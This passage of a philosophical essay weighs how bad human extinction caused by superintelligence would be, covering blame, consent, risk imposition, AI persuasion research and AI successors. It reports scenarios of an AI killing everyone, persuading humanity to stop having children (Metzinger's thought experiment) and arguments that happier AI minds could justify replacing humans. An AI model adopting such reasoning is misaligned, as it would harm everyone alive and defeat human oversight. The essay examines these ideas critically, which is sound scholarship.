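Handfield takes a more moderate position: extinction would be very bad for many people but need not be utterly catastrophic. He starts from the fact that humanity can't last forever. The Sun will engulf the Earth in about five billion years, and even if our descendants move elsewhere, the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. Some generation therefore has to be the last, so the alternative to extinction now is extinction later.

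He thinks the strongest reasons to postpone the end come from the last few generations, because nobody will carry on their projects. He models the welfare of generation i in a history of n generations as:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here pᵢ stands for private goods, which people produce and enjoy within their own generation, and sᵢ(n) for shared goods, which depend on later generations continuing their projects. Suppose the present generation has 100 points of private goods and would gain 20 points of shared goods if another generation followed. If the next generation would also live well, its welfare and the present generation's gain both favour having children. But if the planet were dying and the next generation's welfare would be −200, the present generation would still gain 20 points by creating people whose lives would be terrible.

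Handfield thinks that if humanity lasts long enough, it will almost certainly face what he calls a tragic conflict, in which the living have strong personal reasons to continue the species even though it would be impartially better to stop. He warns that they might be unwilling to recognize that it was time to stop. Shared goods also have negative counterparts. If our descendants destroyed the greatest works of art or committed vicious injustices, our own lives might be worse for it.

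Handfield's argument is most persuasive about the distant future. The impartial case for ending the species holds only if all later generations would face grim conditions, and he accepts that even severe climate change or nuclear war would leave a real chance of recovery. An extinction caused by superintelligence this century would therefore come too early to count as a good exit. It would be bad in all three ways Handfield thinks extinction can be bad, by frustrating the projects of everyone alive, preventing many lives that might have been worth living, and limiting what humanity could achieve.

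The manner of extinction matters to him because it affects the people who live through it. He thinks we should spare people famine, disease and war whether or not the species is ending, so he doesn't treat these evils as reasons in themselves to prolong the species. Extinction through childlessness could avoid them, and would give people time to finish some projects and give up others. But it would still deprive the last generation of successors, and if it began now, humanity would end long before the Sun made life on Earth too grim to continue.

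## Does it matter who causes the extinction, and whether people agree to it?

The views discussed so far judge an extinction by what people go through and what is lost. Many people would say it also matters whether someone caused it. Suppose that in the asteroid case, nobody could have deflected the asteroid, and it kills everyone as quickly and painlessly as the superintelligence does in the sudden case. The same 8.3 billion people die, losing the same average of forty years each, and humanity loses the same future.

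Anyone who ranks outcomes by welfare alone has to judge these two extinctions equally bad, because people's lives go identically in both. A murder usually does more harm than a fatal accident because it also frightens the neighbours and leaves the family bitter, but a sudden extinction leaves no survivors to suffer these effects.

### A worse outcome or a worse act?

One can resist this conclusion by counting the killing, as well as the deaths, as a bad feature of the outcome. In "Rights and Agency" (1982), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed judging outcomes partly by whether people violate each other's rights in them. On this view, eight billion murders are worse than eight billion fatal accidents.

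Suppose a coastguard crew can save either 100 people from murderous pirates or 101 people from a storm. If a murder is even 2 per cent worse than an accidental drowning, the crew should save the 100, but most people would probably send the crew to the storm. In the case of extinction, the extra badness of killing is also small compared with the loss of the future. On the cautious estimate of 130 billion future births, the deaths of the living make up 3.5 per cent of the total loss, so even if killing made each death twice as bad, the total would rise by only 3.5 per cent.

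Alternatively, killing could be wrong without making the outcome worse. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of our goals but don't give us a goal of minimising violations. On this view, nobody may kill an innocent person, even to stop someone else from killing two. The sudden and asteroid cases then end equally badly, but only the sudden case might involve a terrible wrong.

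This fits the coastguard example better, since the crew kill nobody whichever way they go. It also gives different people different reasons. An official who could remove one percentage point of extinction risk from either asteroids or AI would have no reason to prefer one to the other. A company about to build a superintelligence would have a special reason to stop, because it would itself be endangering people. If the company could remove a hypothetical 6 per cent risk from asteroids by creating a 5 per cent risk of its own, a welfare count would permit the trade, but a constraint against killing might forbid it.

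### Could a superintelligence be a murderer?

Neither a rock nor a tiger can commit murder, because neither can understand a moral reason against killing and hold back for that reason. A superintelligence could recite every argument against murder, but it might treat them only as facts about how humans behave.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes three capacities as the standard for crediting an AI system with an ethics of its own: working out moral principles for itself, intending to do what they require, and revising them when it finds inconsistencies. Obeying built-in rules or adjusting to rewards during training is not enough. Lu compares the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on massive search and human-designed evaluation functions, with AlphaGo, whose novel strategies professional Go players began to study. By this standard, today's language models have no ethics of their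 own. Lu leaves open whether full moral responsibility would also require consciousness.

In many extinction stories, the superintelligence kills us to use the atoms in our bodies for something else. It might well fail Lu's test, since it needs no moral principles. A system that sincerely but mistakenly concluded that humanity ought to die could pass, which would make it a better candidate for blame despite its nobler motives. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, assumes that a sentient superintelligence would hold moral beliefs and act on them, but not that greater intelligence brings better morals.

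If the superintelligence is not a moral agent, the sudden case resembles the collapse of a badly built dam, and only the builders could have done wrong. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of a machine that learns can't fully predict or control what it will do, so it may be unfair to blame them for what it does. He called this a "responsibility gap". The gap is narrower for extinction than for most accidents, because the builders can foresee the general danger even if they can't predict how it would happen.

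The makers would still be to blame if the superintelligence were a moral agent, because one party's guilt need not reduce another's. If a prison guard arms an inmate he believes to be murderous and the inmate kills someone, both are responsible for the death.

### Intention, foresight and recklessness

How badly the makers act depends on what they aim at and what they know. People intend a death if they want it for its own sake or as a means to something else. They merely foresee it if they know it will result from what they do but don't aim at it. According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm we merely foresee, even though intending the same harm would be wrong, if the good we achieve is important enough.

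*Contractualism and risk imposition* considers a related test, the Aim Consistency Principle, which gives moral weight to the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the agent intends. Building a system with a small chance of disaster is consistent with wanting to cure diseases, but building one that is nearly certain to kill everyone is not, even if its makers sincerely hope for cures.

The leading AI companies might be guilty of recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. They do not aim to kill anyone, and they do not claim to be certain that their systems will. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is only negligent.

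The heads of the companies can't claim they were unaware of the risk. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When both men addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Amodei said that AI, "if managed poorly", could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Two weeks earlier, an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, in response to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of developing AI recklessly (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*).

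Such statements prove awareness of the risk, but they don't prove that the reasons for taking it are inadequate. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes Amodei's promise to slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, and Altman's view that the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits are great. A company that kept these promises would be far less blameworthy than one that knew of the same risk and continued regardless.

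A common excuse for continuing is that if one company stopped, less careful rivals would carry on. If that is true, stopping might not lower the risk, and a company that considered only welfare would have little reason to stop. The excuse is weaker if there is a moral rule against endangering people, since we don't forgive a contract killer because somebody else was ready to take the job. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio rejected the premise. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and results from choices the companies have made.

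Whether an act was reckless depends on what people knew when they did it, not on what happened afterwards. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know that at the time.

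### May anyone impose such a risk on everyone?

Some philosophers think people have a right not to be endangered, which others can violate even without causing harm. It can't be a right against every risk, because anyone who drives to work puts other people in slight danger. Häggström would not object to a new AI system with a one in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. At one in a million, the expected death toll is 8,000, though he is reluctant to treat that figure as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny chances of enormous harm.

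The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction someone would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He gives his own as 2 per cent, partly because AI might protect us from other dangers. Häggström points out that such a limit offers little protection if it applies to each new system separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

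Consent can make an otherwise outrageous risk acceptable. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who proposes to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The proposal is foolish, but the driver does ask his passengers, whereas nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each of 8.3 billion people a veto and block almost any large project, while any weaker requirement would expose some people to the risk against their will.

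In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström settles for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Nick Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, for not discussing consent. A majority vote would be much better than no vote, but if three-fifths of humanity were in favour, 3.3 billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted. Governments do not agree that the world should decide together. According to Mint, Altman told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Borenstein and Peltz report that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed any new structure for global governance at the same meeting.

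Another possible justification is that the people at risk also share the benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that we may expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they all get to travel.

Suppose a superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone at once and a 95 per cent chance of lengthening people's lives. The expected number of deaths is 415 million. Each person's expected loss from the risk of extinction is a twentieth of their remaining years. The table shows the expected change in years of life, which depends on how many extra years a person would get if all went well.

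| Person | Years left without AI | With 10 extra years | With 3 extra years | With no extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small child | 75 | +5.75 | −0.9 | −3.75 |
| Average person | 40 | +7.5 | +0.85 | −2 |
| Man of eighty-five | 5 | +9.25 | +2.6 | −0.25 |

If the treatment gives everybody ten extra years, the gamble lengthens every person's expected life. If it gives only three, the gamble still helps the average person but shortens the expected lives of small children, who have the most years to lose. Anyone too poor to get the treatment bears the risk without any benefit.

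If we count only the welfare of people now alive, the gamble is worthwhile even for three extra years, because the average person gains. Including future people can reverse this. The ten-year version gives people now alive about 62 billion extra expected years of life, but a 5 per cent chance of losing the future removes about 450 billion on the cautious estimate. The gamble would then be worthwhile only if later generations also lived longer.

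### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualists can't add up gains and losses across people, so they have to decide how strong each person's complaint is. Its strength depends on the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, on an ex ante view, or on what finally happens to them, on an ex post view.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* illustrates the difference with a hazard that officials must release over one of two states. If they choose Florida, Bob Johnson will lose a leg. If they choose California, each of forty million people faces a small risk of death, and it is certain that one of them will die. An ex ante contractualist compares the lost leg with each Californian's tiny risk and chooses California, while an ex post contractualist compares it with the death of whoever turns out to be the victim and chooses Florida.

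*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between the ex post and ex ante views as a dilemma. Counting ex post complaints makes it hard to justify most public policy, because nearly every large road or vaccination programme will kill somebody. Counting ex ante complaints instead threatens to turn contractualism into the cost-benefit analysis that its supporters wanted to avoid. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as viable, while accepting that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities that most people think permissible.

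In the 5 per cent gamble, an ex ante contractualist would compare the strongest complaints on each side. If success would give everyone three extra years, the small child would lose 0.9 expected years from a launch, and the man of eighty-five would lose 2.6 from a refusal. Measured in years, his complaint is stronger. But Scanlon allows complaints from worse-off people to count for more, and a child who dies at five has had far less life than the man has.

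The ex post view is harder to apply here, because either everyone dies or no one does. Compare the gamble with a superintelligence that is certain to kill a random twentieth of humanity and give everyone else ten extra years. Each person's risk of death is 5 per cent in both cases, so an ex ante contractualist would treat them alike. An ex post contractualist would condemn the random killing, since 415 million people are certain to lose their lives, and nobody's complaint about missing ten extra years is as strong as theirs. The gamble, however, will probably have no victims. Unless ex post contractualists count unlikely victims as much as certain ones, they have to discount the victims' complaints by how unlikely the deaths are, which brings their verdict close to the ex ante one. Ex post contractualists, who are usually stricter, may therefore be more lenient about risking everyone than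 about killing a twentieth of humanity for certain. On a further-loss view, the gamble should instead be judged more harshly, because only the gamble puts the whole future at stake.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends "objective ex ante contractualism", on which complaints shrink only in proportion to objective risk, and our ignorance of the facts doesn't weaken them. A finished AI system's goals may already determine whether it will kill us, in which case the 5 per cent reflects only its makers' ignorance. If so, complaints against switching on a lethal system might count in full, however safe it looked.

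People often defend risky activities by saying that anyone who gets hurt can be compensated. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why anyone owes victims a reasonable amount. Extinction raises a more basic problem. Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so AI companies can't use it to justify this risk.

### Dying out by agreement

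In the childless case, the superintelligence kills nobody. Benatar, who wants humanity to die out, accepts a dying-extinction, in which people die naturally and nobody replaces them, but not a killing-extinction, which cuts people's lives short.

His distinction concerns how people die, not whether they agree to the extinction. A superintelligence that secretly sterilised everyone would cause a dying-extinction without consent. Sidgwick thought it would be a crime for everyone to refuse to have children, even if they chose this freely. Finneron-Burns finds nothing wrong with an extinction that everyone freely chooses and nobody suffers from, so on that view a great deal depends on what counts as a free choice.

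Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, describes how a superintelligence might come to favour such an extinction out of kindness. The superintelligence he imagines respects our interests, and we recognise it as an authority on ethics as well as science. It finds that the lives of sentient creatures on Earth contain far more suffering and frustration than they notice, because of an "existence bias", an evolved tendency to do almost anything to go on existing. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, and concludes that our values commit us to reducing suffering above all. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings.

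Metzinger offers this as a tool for thought and assigns it no probability. He notes that anti-natalists generally don't demand that anyone be killed. He also allows that the claim about suffering may be false, or that a superintelligence could make it false by changing our brains. He does not say exactly how the machine would act on its conclusion, but he expects humanity to declare war on it.

People would find it hard to refuse a superintelligence that attributed every objection to existence bias, because it would treat their refusal as more evidence of the bias. Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, doubts that there is a single correct way to teach a machine ethics. If its makers have it infer our values from what we actually choose, it will never conclude that our wish to survive is a bias. If they have it work out what we would want if we were better informed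 and more consistent, it might, depending on how it resolves our inconsistencies. The makers could therefore bear some responsibility for human extinction even if everyone seemed to have chosen not to have children. Gloor suggests that we might accept the machine's conclusion if it could persuade us "without trickery", by intellectual argument alone.

### When does persuasion stop being consent?

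Lies and threats are plainly trickery or worse, but superior knowledge is not. Patients can consent to operations proposed by surgeons who know far more than they do. However, patients can also ask another surgeon, and surgeons have no special power to win arguments, whereas current AI systems appear to have some.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them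 world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved participants, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
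| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but it did not produce a statistically significant improvement in their results. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent came to support it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

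The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

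In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by about 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by about 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers detected no lasting effect on donations from either.

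These results fall far short of showing that an AI could talk humanity out of having children. The participants were paid volunteers, and an opinion about policy or a few pence matters much less to most people than a family. To cause extinction, a superintelligence would have to persuade nearly everyone, since even half of all couples could continue the species, and keep them persuaded until the last people born were too old to have children. But a superintelligence could talk to people every day for decades, and nobody has tested what effect that would have.

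The experiments raise doubts about whether such agreement would be informed. The AI seems to have won by giving people more claims than they could check, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People persuaded in this way have heard arguments but had little chance to judge them. The human persuaders also did better when they made more claims, so the AI's method differed from theirs in degree. Losing an argument to a champion debater doesn't seem to make someone's later choices unfree.

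One test of people's agreement is whether the same system could have led them to the opposite conclusion. A mathematician can convince a class that there is no largest prime number, but would struggle to convince them that there is one. If a superintelligence could persuade people to have six children as easily as none, their agreement would show which side it had taken but very little about who was right. The test is strict, and many people's political and religious beliefs would fail it too.

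A choice to die out would be easier to accept as consent if people knew who was persuading them, heard the opposing case from an equally capable system with different makers, and remained free to have children. Without such conditions, a superintelligence would have wronged people who would otherwise have wanted a family, even though it killed none of them. People would also have limited time to change their minds, since someone who regrets the decision at thirty can usually still have a child, but by fifty it is usually too late. The last children would grow up among adults whom the superintelligence had already persuaded, and might never meet anyone who disagreed.

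## Is extinction less bad if conscious AI successors live on?

The successor case begins like the sudden one, but AI systems then carry on a civilisation of their own. In both cases, nobody consents and the victims lose the same years of life. The cases differ only in what happens afterwards, so successors can make extinction less bad only if something matters besides what happens to the people now alive.

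### Does humanity end if machines replace it?

Under some well-known definitions, the successor case may not count as human extinction. Nick Bostrom, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he sees no reason to think the biological species is what we should value. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), would include in humanity any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

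These definitions differ on which machines qualify. An unconscious superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips would meet Bostrom's definition, because it would be intelligent and come from Earth. It would fail Ord's, because it would not respond to moral reasons. It would probably fail Greaves and MacAskill's too, since many philosophers think nothing can have moral status without consciousness. Bostrom would still call it a catastrophe if such a machine replaced humanity, because his definition of existential risk also covers the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

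Finneron-Burns objects that people who define humanity in this way seem to care about what humans can do rather than about humans themselves. By her definition, humanity requires human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing, so it would also end if everyone alive led a wretched life, for example under a permanent world dictatorship. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why bodies matter. It may make no difference from the point of view of the universe whether humans or robots do the science, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that replacing us with machines would end humanity even if they could do everything we can, and that this would be no better than extinction without successors.

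The last part of her conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone. Someone can agree that humanity ends in the successor case and still think that flourishing conscious machines are better than no successors. Calling the machines "humanity" also doesn't lessen the harm to the 8.3 billion people they killed.

### How much of the loss could successors make up?

On the total view, a good life counts equally whoever lives it, so happy machines make up for some of the lost future. Let V be the value of the future that humans would have had, and p the chance that the successors are conscious. If they are, let their future be worth a fraction q of V. If an unconscious civilisation is worth nothing, the expected value of the successors' future is pqV, and

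remaining loss of the future = V(1 − pq)

If p and q are both one half, the successors make up for a quarter of the lost future, leaving 75 per cent of that loss. No successor can reduce the further loss from the deaths of the living. The table includes these deaths, using the earlier figures of 330 billion years of life for the living and, on the cautious estimate, about 9 trillion for the future.

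| Chance that successors are conscious (p) | Value of their future if they are (q) | Share of the future still lost | Total loss, including the deaths (trillion years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 95% | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | −5% | −0.1 |

In the last row, the successors may not be conscious, but if they are, their future is 1.5 times as good as ours. The total loss is negative, so on the total view, killing everyone is better than leaving us alone. On these figures, the loss is negative whenever pq is above about 1.04. If the future is much larger, the threshold is barely above 1, because the deaths make up less of the total.

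In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which AI systems would make good successors if we failed to build ones that try to do what we want. His tentative guess was that systems flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value we would lose by building them, which matches p = q = 0.5, but he said more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. He called an AI a good successor if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an AI that serves our aims and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which in the formula means pq must be above 0.9. He was thinking mainly about how successors would use the rest of the universe, not what would happen to us on Earth, so his guess leaves out the wrong done to anyone they killed.

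Christiano thought that people who expect to be happy with whatever AI does are picturing it as a child we raise. He wrote that it could just as well resemble a corporation, and that an automated PepsiCo might fill the galaxy with something strange derived from profit. He also distinguished whether an AI can suffer from whether it would be good if the AI got what it wanted, two questions that people often confuse. A conscious machine might deserve kind treatment and still want something worthless. Christiano worried that companies would design systems to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted them would look like a moral monster.

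He did think that some unaligned systems, meaning ones that do not share our aims, would be good successors. His example was a simulated Earth that runs until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. We would then hand over the real world to that civilisation. Its members would be much like us, and it is hard to believe that their lives would matter less because their planet was, say, 10 per cent smaller. He admitted that this would be a hopeless way to build an AI. The example supports only the modest claim that a successor need not share our exact values for its future to be worth something.

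### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, argued in 2024 that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer a future that humans control. Utilitarians want conscious beings, human or not, to have good lives or to get what they want. Anyone who claims that humans would use the universe better must therefore show that unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious, or less likely to create other happy beings, and Barnett doubts both.

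He argues that if octopuses are conscious, as many people believe, then consciousness probably evolved at least twice and is not a rare accident. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a very simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, which a machine could imitate. An AI could also enjoy pursuing a strange goal. People get satisfaction from owning a luxury watch, and it is hard to say why wanting a watch is nobler than wanting a paperclip.

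Barnett notes that few humans are total utilitarians. People usually create conscious creatures other than their own children as a means to something else, as when farmers breed animals for meat. Most people would rather keep wild places wild than cover them with computers running happy minds. AI systems trained on human writing would pick up many of our moral ideas and might be more utilitarian than we are. Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of making AI share our preferences is uncertain and may be close to zero.

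Christiano had doubted that much value would arise by accident, arguing that an AI that does not care about good lives will produce few of them, even if whatever it does want happens to be conscious. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary production yields one unit of welfare as a by-product, and that the same resources would yield a thousand units if someone used them to create good lives. A human civilisation that devoted 1 per cent of its resources to creating good lives would produce about 11 units. An AI civilisation that devoted nothing to this would produce one, so q would be about 0.09. If the AIs devoted the same share as humans, q would be 1.

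Barnett can reply that nobody knows which civilisation would care more about other beings' happiness. But his argument that AIs would resemble us depends on their adopting human values, and he accepts that a system could learn about those values without adopting them. The value of q is therefore a guess about the goals of machines nobody has built, and q would be negative if the successors mostly suffered.

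Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people who die in it, but says it would not be far worse than the deaths from ageing that billions of people face anyway. This seems to understate the difference, because a sudden extinction would take forty years of life from a forty-five-year-old who would otherwise have died of old age at eighty-five.

### Successors as a last resort

In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) avoid the problem of killing by imagining a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change, that we can no longer stop. They want humanity to survive, but in that situation people could build humanoid robots to preserve some of what would otherwise be lost. A robot could succeed a particular person by absorbing their memories, as stories, pictures and sounds, and imitating their character. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the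 Sun* (2021), a mother hopes that a robot will replace her sick daughter in this way. Because people would disagree about which human traits to pass on, Lavazza and Vilaça would let a machine-learning system help choose them.

The alternative to this proposal is a world without people or robots. No one dies to allow the robots to exist, so any value in their existence is a gain.

Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably not be conscious as we are, but would still save part of humanity's value. The robots might act well, and even accept harm for each other's sake, without having moral motives. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until conscious beings existed again. In a published commentary, Walter Glannon asked whether such successors could give rise to value at all. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), Lavazza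 and Vilaça reply that even unconscious robots would have value as a means of bringing conscious life back. Glannon also asked whether machines that always chose rightly would lack our "freedom to fall". Lavazza and Vilaça answer that the robots would need some freedom to cope with a changed planet, so nobody could guarantee how they would behave.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that an unconscious civilisation is worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we wrote great books or became brilliant pianists in that state. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, making great advances in their fields with no conscious being to notice. Bostrom had used the phrase "Disneyland without children" for a similar future in *Superintelligence*.

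The formula can include this dispute. If an unconscious civilisation is worth a fraction r of V, then

remaining loss of the future = V(1 − pq − (1 − p)r)

With p and q at one half, raising r from zero to 0.1 lowers the remaining loss from 75 to 70 per cent. Erler's examples suggest that r is close to zero for the robots' own activities. The examples do not address the suggestion that robots might restore conscious life. That seems the better reason to build them, though nobody knows whether they could do it.

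We might never find out whether the successors were conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test that asks a machine, for example, whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self, and looks at how it handles ideas such as reincarnation. They think advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. A model trained on millions of human accounts of inner life can talk fluently about having one whether or not it does.

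Erler also objects that the proposal accepts extinction too quickly, since the money and effort might be better spent preventing it. He grants that making no plans for the worst case could be irresponsible. But he thinks these plans would work badly against a superintelligence, which might want the successors' computers for itself. If we had friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors from it, that AI could presumably have protected us too.

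He also describes a "benign" extinction, in which people move into conscious machines and survive as individuals, although the species disappears. If the minds in the machines were the same people, nobody would have died. Extinction with AI successors is "malignant" in his terms, because the machines are new individuals and the people are dead.

### Are killers worthy heirs?

Lavazza and Vilaça briefly consider whether a superintelligence that killed us could itself be humanity's "super-successor". Humans would have created and educated it, so it would carry forward much of what we have been. They compare it to Cain, who murdered his brother Abel but whose descendants included both good and bad people. Erler thinks such a superintelligence is unlikely to be a satisfactory heir. In the standard scenarios, the killer is a powerful and typically unconscious tool pursuing a goal that its makers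 specified badly. For instance, it might give everyone cancer to find a cure faster. We have little reason to expect such a tool to have the qualities we would want in a successor.

Many people think a murderer should not inherit from their victim, and many legal systems have rules against it. But this principle concerns what the killer deserves, so it doesn't show that the lives of later generations of machines, which killed nobody, would have no value. Many people alive today descend from conquerors who massacred the previous inhabitants, and few people think their happiness counts for less.

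The killing is also evidence about the AI's goals. Barnett and Christiano were estimating the value of unaligned AIs in general, not of one that has killed everyone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 out of every 100 possible superintelligences care about other beings' welfare. If one of those 20 would kill us all, and 40 of the other 80 would, then only one in 41 of the killers would care about other beings' welfare. Someone who thinks that unaligned AIs would on average create a future half as good as ours should therefore expect a much worse future from those that kill us all.

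Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, predicts that an AI that wiped out humanity would not want other happy minds around and would not become happy itself. He does not insist that biological humans last for ever, so he objects to the lack of happy minds in that future as well as to the deaths. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, tend to be more hopeful. An early statement of the movement's ideas claims that "zombie" intelligence, which has no consciousness, would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. But today's AI systems outperform people at many tasks, and nobody has shown that they needed consciousness to do so.

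### Killing for the sake of happier minds

A superintelligence might also kill us because it cared about happiness. Suppose it accepts the total view and works out that the energy and materials we use could support far happier minds. It kills everyone painlessly and creates those minds, which are as happy as it predicted.

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in 2017, gives an argument that such a machine might seem to be following:

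1. If we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. We will plausibly be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.
3. These creatures could have better lives than humans if the planet's resources went to them.
4. So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

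But the first premise requires the sacrifice to be small, and being killed is not a small sacrifice. The argument therefore supports, at most, a replacement in which people now alive live out their lives well, as they could in the childless case. It is also about what we should do with our own future, so it doesn't show that anyone else may replace us.

The total view has no such limit. On this view, our deaths are a loss of welfare, but killing us is justified if the new minds gain more than we lose. The philosopher Simon Knutsson makes this point against traditional utilitarians. They often reject the view that only suffering matters, on the grounds that it could imply we should destroy the world. Knutsson argues that their own theory could imply we should kill everyone and replace them with happier beings.

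Some utilitarians have tried to avoid this result. Peter Singer suggested in *Practical Ethics* (1979) that one might make up for painlessly killing an animal with no sense of its own future by creating another that is just as happy. He denied that people are replaceable in this way, because killing them defeats their plans and wishes for their own futures. However, a utilitarian who adds up satisfied wishes may still have to approve of replacing humanity if the new minds satisfy enough wishes of their own. Ruling out the killing altogether requires something like Nozick's constraint against killing innocent people.

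On Finneron-Burns's contractualist argument, creating happier AI minds would not make it less wrong to cause human extinction, because those minds would have no complaint if they were never created. Similarly, a landlord who murders a tenant to make room for a happier one does as much wrong as a landlord who murders a tenant and leaves the flat empty.

The comparison would be more complicated if the conscious machines already existed and needed our resources to survive. Their interests would then count even on a person-affecting view, and each could complain about being left to die. We might have to share our resources with them. But their need would still not obviously permit killing us, just as a patient's need for a kidney does not permit killing someone who has two.

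A superintelligence that could travel to other stars would also have little need to choose between humans and AI successors. If it left humans everything within a tenth of the distance it could reach, it would give up only a thousandth of the volume it could reach. Some people have proposed a similar division, with the nearby stars for those who want recognisably human lives and the distant ones for those who want to create as much value as possible. Nearly everyone could then get nearly everything they wanted. A strict total utilitarian would still object, because a thousandth of an enormous future could contain far more happiness than 8.3 billion human lives. Anyone who would spare humanity despite that loss must give some weight to the wrong of killing, or to humans in particular.

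### Favouring our own kind

Barnett argues that wanting to preserve the human species for its own sake is speciesist, because it rules out in advance that an AI civilisation could be equally valuable. People who oppose replacement often accept that they are partial to humans and see nothing wrong with it. They compare it to parents preferring their own children to strangers' children with the same qualities, which doesn't require proof that their own are objectively more valuable. Critics reply that other preferences, such as the urge to hurt our rivals, are just as natural, yet we try to suppress them.

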